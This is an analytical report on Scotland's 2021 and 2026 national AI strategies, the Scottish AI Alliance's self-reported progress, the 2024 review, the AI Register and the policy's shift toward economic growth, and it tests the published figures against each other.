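# The Scottish AI Alliance's progress reports and the renewal of Scotland's AI Strategy

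## The 2021 strategy and the body set up to deliver it

Scotland is part of the United Kingdom but has its own parliament and government, which run health, education, policing and much of economic development. On 22 March 2021 the Scottish Government published Scotland's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), a five-year plan for AI that is "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive". A partnership called the Scottish AI Alliance delivered the plan and reported on its own progress every year. It closed in March 2026, when a second strategy replaced the first.

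Much of the public record of the first strategy comes from the Alliance's own reports. How far readers can rely on them depends partly on what ministers chose to promise in 2021 and whom they put in charge of delivering it.

### What the strategy promised

Ministers had committed to an AI strategy in their programme for 2019-20. They asked The Data Lab, Scotland's publicly supported innovation centre for data and AI, to lead the work. Kate Forbes, who was finance secretary by the time of publication, chaired a steering committee that included business groups, universities, charities and the Scottish Trades Union Congress. The strategy drew on a public consultation, and the whole process took more than 18 months.

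The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) sets out a vision for the country to be "a leader" in developing and using "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI. Adapting a House of Lords committee's definition, it defines AI as technologies that let computers do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. The strategy was published 20 months before ChatGPT was released, and its glossary covers expert systems and neural networks but has no entry for generative AI.

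The government looked abroad for its principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies, issued its AI Principles in 2019. Under these, AI should benefit people and the planet, and systems should respect human rights and the rule of law and stay secure and safe throughout their life. People should be able to understand and challenge the results, and whoever builds or runs the systems should answer for how they work. UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, published draft guidance on AI and children in 2020. Under this guidance, governments and companies should protect children, provide fairly for their needs and rights, and give them a part in shaping the technology. Nine requirements, on matters such as privacy, safety and inclusion, give the details.

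The government's commitment to each was fairly soft. It would be "guided by" the OECD text and would "adopt" the UNICEF guidance, but it promised only to "consider" the nine requirements. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Advancing AI for Scotland* (2024), the midpoint review of the strategy, cited the use of UNICEF's guidance as setting Scotland apart internationally. That is plausible, though the reviewers belonged to the group that had been overseeing the strategy.

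The Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* sets out 38 actions below the principles, sorted into three "tracks" and three periods. An annex lists them all, and they are divided as follows.

| Track | First 100 days | Rest of first year | Year 2 and beyond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective leadership through the Alliance | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Foundations for success (skills, data, investment) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
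| AI powerhouse (adoption, innovation, public sector) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 7 | 18 | 13 | 38 |

Twenty-five of the strategy's 38 actions were due within a year, and the other 13 had four years to run and no set dates. Many of the early actions were preparatory. In the first year the government was to develop an engagement plan, a plan to attract investment and research funding, a plan to influence global standards, and proposals for a framework on the value of data. Much of what the public might notice came later or was loosely defined. A register of "trusted algorithms" used in the public sector and an advocacy and recourse service for people were both due in the second year or later. The service would have put into practice the OECD principle that people should be able to challenge an AI system's output, but the government would set it up only "if appropriate", the broadest qualification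 attached to any of the actions.

Business adoption was part of the strategy from the start. One of the three tracks, "Build an AI Powerhouse", included a first-year action to speed up the services that help firms adopt AI. The executive summary ended its pitch with the line "when it comes to AI, Scotland means business". Even the case for ethics was partly commercial, since the government argued that good principles would make Scotland competitive in a market where buyers were starting to care about them. In the press, Davidson's *Trust and ethics placed at heart of Scotland's artificial intelligence strategy* (*Holyrood* magazine, 2021) led with the values, while Kelly's *Scotland's AI Strategy Outlines Ambitious Plans to Become 'AI Powerhouse'* led with the economics.

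The government treated public trust as the condition for getting any benefit from AI, so its argument put ethics first and adoption followed from it. Any claim that Scotland later changed course has to start from a strategy that already included both aims.

### Who ran the Alliance

The strategy described the Alliance as an "open-to-all stakeholder group" and proposed four circles. A Leadership Circle of senior figures would oversee everything. A Delivery Circle, drawn from the AI community and related businesses, would carry out the programmes of work. Anyone with an interest could join a Community Circle and comment. A Support Circle of staff from The Data Lab and the Scottish Government would handle administration, money and communications.

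The staff's formal role was administrative support, but in practice they became most of the organisation. According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Communications and Engagement*, a chapter of its first yearly report, the Delivery and Community Circles had become a group of "critical friends" within a year. Their members could join The Data Lab's online forum and comment on drafts, and the Alliance planned to put larger pieces of work out to paid tender. An account of the first year in the technology publication Futurescot called the Support Circle the Alliance's "engine room", which seems about right.

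The team set up to deliver the strategy was small. The Data Lab, which is part of the University of Edinburgh, began hiring in May 2021, and the new team started in August. A later staff page of the Scottish AI Alliance lists four people at The Data Lab, under Steph Wright as head of the Alliance, and three AI policy officials in the Scottish Government. The Alliance's *SAIA 5 Year Report* (2026) thanks 14 team members across the five years, nine at The Data Lab and five in government.

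The Leadership Circle, soon known as the Leadership Group, sat above the staff in a non-executive role, offering them "guidance and prioritisation". The government recruited the group by open call, and the Scottish AI Alliance (2021) announced 13 members on 7 June 2021, the day they first met. They came from universities, a college, a law firm, the consultancy EY, a marketing trade body and several technology businesses. No member was listed as affiliated with a trade union, although the strategy had named unions among those who would help to shape Scotland's AI future. The group agreed to meet quarterly.

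Ministers appointed the chair. The first was Gillian Docherty, then chief executive of The Data Lab, who served a two-year term. Turner's *Scottish AI Alliance Announces New Chair*, a report from the Alliance's 2023 conference in Glasgow, names Catriona Campbell of EY as Docherty's successor. The Alliance also had two "senior responsible officers", the British civil service's term for the people who answer for a programme. According to The Data Lab's *The Scottish AI Alliance*, these were its own chief executive and the Scottish Government's chief data officer. When the Leadership Group wound up in spring 2024, a Governance Group of five outside members replaced it.

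These arrangements overlapped a good deal. In 2021 the head of The Data Lab chaired the circle that oversaw The Data Lab's staff. The Leadership Circle was to report directly to ministers, yet the Scottish AI Alliance's *Leadership Group* page, which shows the membership up to April 2024, lists the minister responsible for AI and the chief data officer. In a country of Scotland's size, the same few people will often hold overlapping roles, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone abused their position. But progress was judged largely by the people responsible for delivering it. The outside check in the original design was the Scottish Parliament, which ministers were to inform about progress.

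### What the Alliance could and could not do

The Alliance could bring people together, publish guidance, teach and advise. Its early work included a website and podcast, an annual conference, an online course for the public, and a practical guide called the Scottish AI Playbook. When it rewrote its objectives in 2024, it described its role in much the same terms. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Beyond Year 3* (2024) commits it to "convene", "support", "engage and collaborate" and "advise", with the advice covering every Scottish Government policy area and all Scottish public bodies.

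The Alliance had no power to regulate AI or to tell a health board or council what to do. It could ask public bodies to fill in the Scottish AI Register, a public website listing AI systems they use or are developing, but only ministers could require it. The register went live in March 2023. A year later, the minister responsible for AI, Richard Lochhead (2024), announced the Scottish Government's decision to make its use compulsory. The 2024 review mentioned the potential to put the Alliance on "a more substantive footing", which suggests some frustration with its limited powers.

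Scottish ministers also had limited powers over AI. The Scotland Act 1998, which set up the Scottish Parliament, reserves a list of subjects to the UK and devolves everything else. AI involves both reserved and devolved subjects. The Scottish Government can decide how hospitals and schools use AI, and it can fund businesses that want to adopt it. Copyright and other intellectual property are reserved to the UK Government, as Lochhead (2026) noted in a letter to a parliamentary committee. So a Scottish minister can require a public body to disclose that it uses a language model, but can only lobby the UK Government to change the law on whether the model's developer may train it on a Scottish novelist's books.

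The 2021 strategy postponed dealing with this problem. One of the first-year actions was to "identify the regulatory and financial levers Scotland has", such as funding and procurement, and to work out where the country would have to influence others instead. The government therefore settled on 38 actions before it had listed the tools it had to carry them out.

### The promise to report

The strategy stated that "Scottish Ministers will be accountable for its delivery" and that they would report on progress every year. Action 1.8 made this a commitment to "Publish a State of AI report to review progress" at the end of the first year "and in subsequent years". The government kept formal responsibility for the strategy, but the Alliance, its delivery partner, wrote and published these reports, with forewords by ministers and officials.

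The strategy set no numerical targets, so a progress report had very little to measure against. It was linked to the National Outcomes, the Scottish Government's general statement of the kind of country it wants (healthy, well educated, free from discrimination and so on), and used them as labels for its case studies. But it did not pick indicators from them or say how far AI should advance any of them. It included some figures, for instance that 960 students in Scotland were studying AI in 2019-20, but did not say how many there should be by 2026. It also did not explain what being "a leader" would consist of, or which countries Scotland should be compared with. Two actions planned for the first year, developing "key international benchmarks" and auditing Scotland's AI sector, might have supplied the missing measures later.

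With a list of actions but no targets, a State of AI report could record outputs quite well, such as workshops held or guides published. There was no agreed way to show outcomes, which are the changes that result from such work, such as firms using AI more safely than they otherwise would have.

Even the outputs were hard to assess. The seven actions for the first 100 days had the firmest deadline in the strategy, and Forbes wrote in her *Foreword* to the first report that all of them had been finished on schedule. Several were easy to finish because the government only had to "begin work" on the Playbook or "work with partners" on alignment. Even so, one appears to have been late. Action 1.1 included a start on "an effective mechanism to ensure civil society's full participation", but the Alliance's own chapter in the same report dates the beginning of that effort to a workshop in July 2021,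 after the 100 days had ended on 30 June. The delay of a few weeks did no harm, but it shows that the first report applied its one firm test loosely.

The list of actions did not last the five years either. In the second report Tom Wilkinson, the government's chief data officer, saw no need to change course but wrote that the actions needed updating. A year later the Alliance judged that they had become less relevant, adopted its new objectives (again without numbers) and replaced the State of AI report with an "Impact Report". From the fourth year on, readers could no longer track progress simply by comparing a report with the original 38 actions.

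The main documents after the 2021 strategy are these:

- 30 March 2022: *State of AI Report 21-22*, launched at the Alliance's first annual conference
- 2023: *State of AI Report 22-23*
- January 2024: *Advancing AI for Scotland*, the 2024 review, which Lochhead had commissioned in June 2023
- Spring 2024: *State of AI Report 23-24*, the last under that name
- 2025: the Impact Report for 2024-25, from the Scottish AI Alliance (2025)
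- March 2026: the Alliance's five-year report
- 20 March 2026: *Scotland's AI Strategy 2026-2031*, the second national strategy

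## What the Alliance reported about its own work

In its first State of AI report, for 2021-22, the Scottish AI Alliance grouped its work into ten programmes, in areas such as data, skills, investment and children. The chapters open with the numbered actions from the strategy, so readers can check the progress on each one. The work that year was mostly preparation. By March 2022 the staff had started a newsletter and a podcast and held the first Scottish AI Summit, in Edinburgh and online, with 62 speakers and over 700 delegates. In *Closing Remarks*, Albert King, then the government's chief data officer, called the strategy a "catalyst" for other initiatives.

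The biggest project was the Scottish AI Playbook, which was meant to turn the strategy's principles into practical advice. The staff first ran workshops with six groups of likely users, from researchers and educators to charities and start-ups. They explain in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 2 Scottish AI Playbook* that they chose a wiki, a site that its readers write and edit, because these groups had such a range of needs. The full wiki opened in July 2022, a month late. The second report's chapter on it, *Programme 2 Scottish AI Playbook* for 2022-23, lists six partner organisations and mentions a small group of volunteer editors.

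The second report also covers the launch of the Scottish AI Register. The Register came out of CivTech, a government scheme in which companies compete to solve problems set by public bodies. The Finnish start-up Saidot won the challenge on how to give citizens "trust and agency" over algorithms in the public sector, and it built the public site. Each entry covers what data an AI system uses, how the system works, who is responsible for it and how humans oversee it. The public can send in questions and comments. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 8 Develop Public Sector Capacity for AI Adoption* reports that the Register opened in March 2023 with two entries, "a modest number". On public engagement, the Alliance's *Programme 4 Communications and Engagement* reports that three workshops on how communities would like to be involved drew 35 people in all.

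For 2023-24 the Scottish AI Alliance dropped the numbered programmes and gave each product or activity its own chapter. The reporting was still fairly frank. *Scottish AI Playbook* records that a public survey about the wiki got 18 replies, and only half the respondents had visited it before. The staff then studied 40 other playbooks and decided on a new version.

The main new product that year was Living with AI, a free online course for people with no technical background, which opened in September 2023. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Living with AI* gives June 2023 as the "originally suggested" launch date and explains the three-month delay. But in the first report, the staff had promised the course for autumn 2022, under the name Demystifying AI. It was therefore about a year late, which readers would notice only by comparing the editions.

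### The 2024 review

In June 2023 Lochhead told the Scottish Parliament that he was commissioning an independent review of how to get the most from AI while controlling its risks. Gilmour's *Innovation minister calls for urgent four nations summit on AI* (2023) reported that the Alliance's own Leadership Group would carry it out. The Scottish AI Alliance's *AI Independent Review* (2024), a call for views on the draft, describes the group's members as "independent experts". Most of them worked outside government, but the foreword to the review itself introduces them as the group that "leads on delivery of the Strategy".

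Government officials supported them. Fotheringham (2024), an official who led the project, recalls in *AI Independent Review* helping to develop the 2021 strategy, spending hours on the Alliance's structure and role, and then returning to help write the review.

A small project group of volunteers from the Leadership Group covered seven themes: people and society, the public sector, business, research, leadership, skills, and technical infrastructure. The evidence came from web and literature searches, conferences and events, the files of the 2021 strategy, and contributions from other members. The team condensed it into a discussion paper, and the volunteers turned their responses to the paper into observations and then recommendations. Their list of sources includes no new survey. They conceded that they had little data on Scottish opinion, but thought it "reasonable to infer" that Scots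 felt much as people did elsewhere.

The initial report of January 2024 kept the strategy's vision unchanged and added 21 recommendations under the seven themes. These are the main ones:

- **People and society:** keep talking to the public, especially marginalised groups, and measure trust regularly, "perhaps" through an AI Trust Index for Scotland.
- **Public sector:** share good practice through the Public Sector AI Task Force, a forum for officials, and build on earlier CivTech projects.
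- **Business:** help firms to understand AI, develop a few existing strengths into "strategic AI capabilities", and work with the Scottish National Investment Bank and the enterprise agencies to find money for ambitious AI companies.
- **Research:** find out who is active in AI research and encourage them to collaborate.
- **Leadership:** recruit a network of AI Champions, settle on a clearer AI brand for Scotland, and reform the Alliance's own structure.
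- **Skills and infrastructure:** join up AI teaching from school to workplace, and support projects such as energy-efficient data centres and supercomputers.

Most of these recommendations are unobjectionable but hard to check, because they mostly use verbs like "encourage", "explore" and "support", and none has a budget. The trust index was the exception, since it would have produced a number that could rise or fall. The reviewers criticised some things, including the poor fit between the AI strategy and the government's other technology plans. But they did not say which of the 38 actions from 2021 had been completed, and they named the value of the Alliance itself as a highlight.

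### The response that did not come

The Scottish AI Alliance's *Independent Review of AI in Scotland* (2024) reports 52 responses to the call for views, most of them broadly supportive, and gives spring 2024 as the expected date of the government's formal response. In his foreword to the last State of AI report, Lochhead supported the recommendations, with a particular focus on business, skills and technical infrastructure, and promised that a full response would follow.

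A year later the government had still not responded to the review. In 2025 a government spokesperson told Futurescot that ministers were "at the stage of considering that review" and meant to publish a refreshed strategy later that year. That June, Lochhead (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee about a forthcoming AI Action Plan, in which the government would consider the Register and the Playbook. He did not mention the review. The new strategy came out in March 2026, about two years after the Alliance had expected a response, and seems to have taken the place of one.

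The Alliance acted on the proposals within its own power, replacing the Leadership Group with a smaller body and rebuilding the Playbook for businesses. A summary of the 2026 strategy by the accountancy body ICAS, *AI Strategy for Scotland 2026-2031*, lists the appointment of AI Industry Champions among the strategy's first-year actions. These champions will report to an expert board, whereas the reviewers had wanted champions to promote the Alliance. The trust index seems to have disappeared, since neither of the Alliance's later reports gives a result from one.

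The reviewers had asked only that the Task Force share good practice "such as use of the Scottish AI Register". Two months later, Lochhead went further and made registration compulsory, the best-known decision of the period. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*, a reply to a freedom of information request, officials attributed the decision to the 2021 promise of a register and a growing awareness of how AI might affect citizens, and did not cite the review.

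### From progress to impact

The Scottish AI Alliance's *Impact Report* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. Its main chapters are about people, businesses and trust, with another on the Alliance's "thought leadership". The writing is closer to marketing than that of the State of AI reports. The staff called the period their "most impactful year to date" and the Playbook "indispensable".

The Alliance relaunched the Playbook in October 2024 as a guide for organisations new to AI. It now offered a main guide, a glossary, case studies, a library of 23 resources from 16 partners, and a six-stage "maturity framework" that runs from a firm's first look at AI to full transformation. Researchers and educators, two of the six groups the staff had planned the wiki for, were no longer a main audience. By the time of the Impact Report, users had downloaded the main guide 642 times and the glossary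 228 times.

At the Scottish AI Alliance's People's Panels, members of the public learned about AI and debated its benefits and drawbacks. A panel on climate met in March 2025, with the Glasgow School of Art as partner, and a panel on health and care met later that year, with the government's digital health directorate. In the Alliance's five-year report, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026), the chief data officer wrote that such work had "directly influenced policy", but he named no policy. The Impact Report makes the more guarded claim that people can influence decisions "when there's political will to make that possible". The clearest use of the climate panel's findings was in the Alliance's own teaching materials.

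The other strand was a three-year project on children's rights and AI with the charity Children's Parliament and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. More than 140 pupils in the last three years of primary school looked at how AI affected their rights and drew up twelve "Calls to Action" for adults. They presented their findings at the 2023 and 2024 summits, and the partners later produced a teaching pack and a guide for people who work in AI. The project came closer than anything else the Alliance did to following UNICEF's guidance that children should help shape the technology. In 2024-25 the team spent 19 days in six schools. This is probably the right way to do the work, though it is slow and fairly expensive for the small number of children involved.

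### Testing the figures

Nearly all the numbers in these reports are outputs. Several of them also appear in more than one edition, which allows a rough check.

| Measure | State of AI report 2023-24 | Impact Report 2024-25 | Five-year report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had started Living with AI | 1,000+ | 1,500+ | none given |
| Completion rate | about 15% | 34% | 34% |
| Partner organisations offering the course | none given | 17 | 17 |
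| People with access through partners | none given | none given | 17,000+ |
| Entries in the Register | none given | 22 | 20+ |
| Visits to the Register's website | none given | 8,484 | 8,000+ |

If the course's 34% completion rate applies to all 1,500 learners, about 510 people finished. That is hard to reconcile with the previous year's figure of about 150 finishers among the first 1,000 learners. Unless many early starters finished late, about 360 of the next 500 learners, or 72%, would have had to finish. Perhaps the 34% covers only the version that the Alliance relaunched in March 2025, in which case the total is nearer 320 (150 from the first 1,000 and 170 from the next 500). Either figure is respectable for a free course. The Alliance compared its rate with an industry average of 12.6%, which comes from a 2015 study. A year earlier, it had cited a 2019 study with a range of 3% to 6%,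 which would have made its rate look better.

The 17,000 figure counts people who "have access" to the course because their college or employer hosts it, whether or not they have opened it. The five-year report gives this number in place of the earlier count of individual learners, so anyone who reads only that edition will see a figure more than ten times the last known number of learners. In 2024 the minister, Lochhead, similarly wrote that the course had helped over a thousand people understand AI better, when a thousand was the number who had started it.

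The Register's figures are the most awkward, because registration was supposed to be compulsory by then. In *Increasing AI transparency*, which announced the mandate, the Scottish Government promised that "every project using AI" would go on the Register, starting with government departments. The number of entries rose from two in March 2023 to 22 in March 2025. The 2026 figure of "20+" could mean a few more entries or no increase. In March 2026 Lochhead told a parliamentary committee that use of the Register "remains mandated for the public sector", but the five-year report describes a requirement only on the Scottish Government and its core agencies.

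The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), a freedom of information reply sent in December 2025, partly explains this. Officials wrote that work to extend the Register across Scotland was continuing, and that the requirement leaves out AI that the government delivers centrally. They also confirmed that there is no other central list of AI systems. Without one, nobody can work out what share of the public sector's AI the 22 entries represent. The Task Force had 220 members when the Register had 22 entries. Many will have joined just to learn, but the gap suggests that the Register was missing a good deal.

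The claims made for the register nevertheless grew. In 2024 the government called Scotland the first part of the UK to mandate one, and by 2026 Lochhead was calling it "the first country in the world" to do so. The Alliance's second report had noted that the Netherlands would make its own register compulsory from 2025, so the later claim can be true only if Scotland's mandate is dated from the start of a phased rollout that was still unfinished.

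In the five-year report, the Alliance states that over 120,000 children "have benefited" from the teaching pack, which it had planned to release in summer 2025. It does not explain how it counted them or what the benefit was. The same page lists about 6,000 views for the videos that children made for other children. A class of 20 for every view would make 120,000, but this is guesswork, and a class does not necessarily benefit from watching a video. The 140 children who took part in the project are much better documented.

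The Alliance's closest evidence of an outcome comes from two regional summits, after which 60% of attendees in Dundee and 50% in Glasgow felt more certain about AI and its effect on society. The Alliance does not say how many people answered, and people can feel more certain without being better informed. The Data Lab's own account of the programme lists the attendance of over 1,400 people at the summits as a "key outcome", although attendance does not show what effect the summits had. In the Impact Report, the Alliance wrote that it had reached "a significant portion of the Scottish population". Its community sessions, course and regional summit tickets add up to roughly 2,800 people, in a country of about 5.5 million.

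Self-reports like these are decent evidence of what the Alliance did but poor evidence of its effect. There is no reason to doubt that the workshops took place or that the guides exist, and the small numbers in the early editions suggest that staff were willing to publish unflattering figures. But the Alliance chose what to count, stopped giving some figures when it changed format, and never compared the people it had reached with people it had not. Nobody tried to find out whether firms that used the Playbook went on to handle AI more responsibly than firms that did not.

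### A reordering of priorities

The five-year report ends with a statement by Steph Wright, head of the Alliance, and Jeremy Darot, the Scottish Government's head of AI and data science. They wrote that a "broad, values-led mission" had become a programme about adoption, scale and economic potential. They called this "not a rejection of ethics, but a reordering of priorities", and attributed it to global pressures, political cycles and the urgency of making Scotland and the UK competitive. They added that when people speak of growth, someone should ask "for whom?"

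This account deserves more weight than most of the report's statistics because it comes from the two people closest to the work, one of them a government official, and appeared in a celebratory publication. They offered no supporting documents, and business adoption had been in the strategy from the start, so "reordering" is probably the right word. The Alliance's output is consistent with their account. The Playbook began as a wiki for six kinds of user and became a guide to adoption for organisations, and in January 2026 Alliance staff were running workshops in Inverness, Dundee and Gretna for the government's new AI adoption programme.

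In the business chapter of its Impact Report, the Scottish AI Alliance told firms that "in some cases not adopting AI is a perfectly valid business decision". That is unusual advice from a publicly funded body with a brief to help businesses benefit from AI. The Alliance reported that about 200 businesses attended its workshops that year, but not how many of them went on to adopt AI or decided against it.

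## The 2026 strategy and the end of the Alliance

The second strategy grew out of a business programme. The Scottish Government's Programme for Government for 2025-26, its annual list of what ministers intend to do, came out on 6 May 2025. In it, ministers promised to launch AI Scotland, a "national transformation programme" shared between business, universities, public agencies and government, and to start a national scheme to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Lochhead quoted the commitment to the Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee that June. The passage he quoted said Scotland was to be a "supplier/creator of AI, and not just a consumer", with more start-ups, talent and investment, but did not mention trust or ethics.

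Lochhead had also promised the committee an AI Action Plan by the end of the year, and members held a short inquiry to inform it. According to the Scottish Parliament's *The economic potential of Artificial Intelligence*, the inquiry's remit included economic value, infrastructure, the workforce and the "governance, accountability and transparency" of AI systems. Members heard ten witnesses over three sessions in November 2025, most of them from technology and consulting businesses. The others included a Heriot-Watt University professor, the head of The Data Lab and a representative of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. None of the ten came from a trade union, a regulator or a campaign group.

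Johnson (2026), the committee's convener, sent the findings to Lochhead on 6 January 2026 in a letter titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish economy*. Members mostly wanted the government to move faster. They agreed that "the biggest risk is inaction" and repeated complaints that public bodies are slow to adopt new technology. Peter Proud of the software firm Forrit said he had to win over each of Scotland's 14 NHS boards separately. Sarah Ronald of the company Nile said her firm does not work with the public sector at all because "the velocity is so slow". Heather Thomson, chief executive of The Data Lab, suggested that the new strategy build on the Alliance's work and make Scotland a leader in responsible AI.

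By then the action plan had missed its deadline and become part of a full strategy, due in the spring. Officials had gathered views at workshops with over 100 experts, business leaders, academics and charities. Hosts of the consultation events included The Data Lab, the trade body ScotlandIS and the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. A six-member group from the Scottish Technology Council, which advises ministers, guided the work. The Scottish AI Alliance lists three of the six (Michael Boniface, Georgios Leontidis and Ewa Luger) among the people who served on its leadership and advisory groups, so people connected to the Alliance had some say in what replaced it. The 2021 strategy had gone through a public consultation and a steering committee with a trade union seat, but the acknowledgements in the 2026 strategy mention neither.

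Forbes, by then deputy first minister, launched the strategy on 20 March 2026, seven weeks before the Scottish Parliament election. Lochhead's (2026) point-by-point reply to the committee is dated three days later.

### Purpose, layers and phases

The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* sets the single purpose of using AI for "responsible and inclusive growth" in the economy and for the good of society as a whole. It adds that this "demands an ethical approach". The diagram that sums up the action plan omits "inclusive" and gives the purpose as "responsible growth".

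The plan is organised into eight explicitly unranked layers, which ministers call the AI Stack. Six run from the people who use AI, through adoption and skills, companies and products, and research, to data centres and semiconductors (the chips AI runs on). Data and regulation form rings around these six because they affect all of them. For each layer, the strategy gives a case for change, actions due by 2027 and outcomes expected by 2031.

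That last feature matters because the committee had asked which areas the government was prioritising, and why. Lochhead answered by pointing to the Stack. He also did not choose between the two roles members had put to him, which were helping ordinary businesses adapt and trying to become a global centre for AI. The strategy has actions for both, and lists six sectors of strength, from life sciences to satellites. This leaves a small country with limited money many choices to make later.

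The five years fall into three phases: 2026-27, 2027-29 and 2029-31. Lochhead promised to publish an update with an evaluation of delivery at the end of each, making three reports in five years. The 2021 strategy had promised one a year, and a witness, Professor Mark Schaffer, had suggested an annual review to the committee. A proper evaluation would still be more useful than the Alliance's yearly lists of activities, but Lochhead did not say who would carry it out.

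Ministers picked out ten actions to complete by the end of March 2027:

1. Make AI Scotland the flagship programme for delivery, and use it to show the world Scotland's strengths in AI.
2. Appoint AI Industry Champions for priority sectors and regions, who will report to an independent Expert Advisory Board.
3. Start a nationwide engagement programme to hear people's concerns and build trust.
4. Put in place a framework for the safe, ethical and efficient use of AI in health and social care.
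5. Relaunch the AI adoption programme for smaller firms, with a new AI Leadership Academy.
6. Set up a Future Jobs Panel to study AI's effect on work and guide skills planning.
7. Pilot an accelerator that links fast-growing AI companies with experienced entrepreneurs and investors.
8. Launch an innovation programme that brings AI expertise into public services.
9. Promote Scotland as a place for green data centres, and make the most of the AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire.
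10. Pilot a "data matchmaking" scheme through which organisations can use trusted public-sector datasets.

Nearly all of these are outputs, and the government can complete most of them by launching something. The outcomes for 2031 are more ambitious but have no numerical targets. For instance, the strategy records that 30.7% of Scottish businesses use AI but sets no figure for 2031. The only action in the eight layers with a quantity is a promise to hold "at least one" national event for AI companies.

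### The £23 billion forecast

The economic case rests largely on one forecast, which the public body Scottish Enterprise commissioned from GC Insight. As Lochhead and Forbes present it in the strategy, AI could add more than £23 billion a year to Scotland's GDP by 2035, and £140.75 billion in total between 2025 and 2035, "with the right investment and leadership across our economy". They do not say how much investment would be enough, or how the figures would change without it.

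*Harnessing the benefits of AI*, the Scottish Government's press release for the launch, said the "AI sector" could be "worth £23 billion to the Scottish economy by 2035". It did not mention that this depends on investment and leadership, and it presented a gain spread across the whole economy as the value of one industry. It also called the analysis "independent", although Scottish Enterprise is one of the agencies delivering AI Scotland. Eunson's (2026) report for the local news site Midlothian View, *Scotland a “serious global player” in capitalising on AI economy*, correctly gave the sum as yearly but also left out the conditions.

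The timing looks optimistic too. A steady climb from nothing in 2025 to £23 billion in 2035 would total about £127 billion, so a total of £140.75 billion implies large early gains. On the same page, ministers cite the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, which expects only that productivity benefits "could begin to materialise" within the next decade. The £140.75 billion forecast is best read as an estimate of what is possible if most things go well.

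### What changed from 2021

In 2021 the vision was for Scotland to lead in "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI, and economic benefit was supposed to follow from that. In 2026 the goal is growth that is "responsible and inclusive". The Scottish Government's public summary of the policy, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, fairly describes the new strategy as keeping the old principles "while adding a stronger focus on economic growth".

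The lists of actions also start differently. The first action in 2021 was to set up the Alliance and a way for civil society to take part fully. The first in 2026 is to establish AI Scotland as a flagship and advertise Scotland's strengths, and the second is to appoint champions from industry. Public engagement and the health framework come third and fourth, ahead of the adoption programme, so ministers had not put ethics last.

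AI Scotland has a narrower range of partners than the Alliance had. Kelly reported in 2021 that the Alliance's leaders came from the private, public and third sectors and from academia. For AI Scotland, the Scottish Government names The Data Lab, ScotlandIS and the enterprise agencies, and describes a "triple helix" of business, academia and the public sector. The helix does not include charities or community groups, though the government says in the chapter on risk that it intends to work with community groups and trade unions, among others.

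That chapter is a table of seven risks. Five are possible harms to privacy, jobs, the environment, gender equality and particular industries. The other two, shortages of renewable energy and computing infrastructure, are mainly obstacles to growth. Each risk has a "mitigating outcome", but several of these are just statements that the problem will be dealt with. For gender inequality, the outcome is that impacts "are identified and mitigated". Greenberg, in *Scotland’s New AI Strategy*, an analysis for the technology news site DIGIT, took this as a sign that solutions "are yet to be fully developed". Greenberg also found little on how the effects will differ between regions. Both criticisms seem right, though ministers promised to assess the impact on equality, human rights and privacy as they work out each policy.

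The 2026 strategy keeps much of the earlier ethical programme, including the OECD principles and the Register, although none of the new actions explicitly extends the Register. The government also promises free access to AI learning for everyone. A new health and care framework applies the principles in the service where mistakes could hurt people most. Albert King of NHS National Services Scotland spoke at the launch of balancing care with pace, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's *Scottish Government unveils five year AI plan to drive growth and innovation*.

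Ministers went further on regulation than in 2021. They plan to lobby for a UK law that gives the OECD principles legal force, and to review whether Scotland needs its own safeguards in devolved areas. They also want UK rules to fit with the European Union's AI Act. They argue that a Scottish firm selling into Europe has to prove that it meets the Act, and that this is harder when its home country has no comparable law. These plans are weak because ministers can only ask for the UK law, and the devolved review commits them to nothing beyond a report. Greenberg instead raised the burden on business as a weakness of the strategy, but ministers themselves cite that burden as a reason to change UK policy.

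The 2026 strategy omits two parts of the 2021 programme. It does not mention UNICEF's guidance on children, which the government had promised to adopt, and it presents young people mainly as future workers and users in need of skills. It also includes no successor to the advocacy and recourse service, which would have helped people challenge decisions made with AI.

The main additions are physical and commercial. The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, an area the UK Government has chosen for data centres, is supposed to bring over £8 billion of private investment and 3,400 jobs. Ministers want to find uses for the waste heat from data centres and to publish guidance on what makes one "green". They admit that AI needs a lot of electricity and that "choices have to be made" about who gets it, but the UK Government is responsible for grid connections. Ministers also hope to build on a cluster of more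 than 50 Scottish semiconductor companies. The scale-up accelerator responds to repeated complaints to the committee that promising Scottish firms sell themselves to foreign buyers before they grow large.

### Condition or foundation?

One reading of these changes is that ethics used to be the aim and is now a condition on the pursuit of growth. The head of the Alliance and the government's head of AI said something close to this in the five-year report. The other reading is that ministers have built ethics into everything instead of treating it as a separate project. The accountancy body ICAS leaned towards this second reading in June 2026, when it named "a strong emphasis on responsibility" as one of the strategy's defining features.

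As a rough check, the table counts the actions in the Stack that deal directly with ethics, public trust, safeguards or people's understanding of AI.

| Layer | Actions due by 2027 | On ethics, trust, safeguards or understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 6 |
| Adoption and skills | 5 | 1 |
| Companies and products | 5 | 0 |
| Innovation, research and development | 5 | 0 |
| Data centres and infrastructure | 5 | 0 |
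| Semiconductors | 3 | 0 |
| Data | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation | 4 | 4 |
| All | 37 | 12 |

A more generous count would include the Future Jobs Panel and the work on green data centres and waste heat. Even then, ethics is concentrated in two layers, and none of the 13 actions for companies, research and semiconductors addresses it. The strategy does mention responsibility in places where it has no actions to support it. For example, it expects AI companies to develop products "with public trust" by 2031, so that responsible innovation counts as "a competitive strength", but no action in that layer would bring this about.

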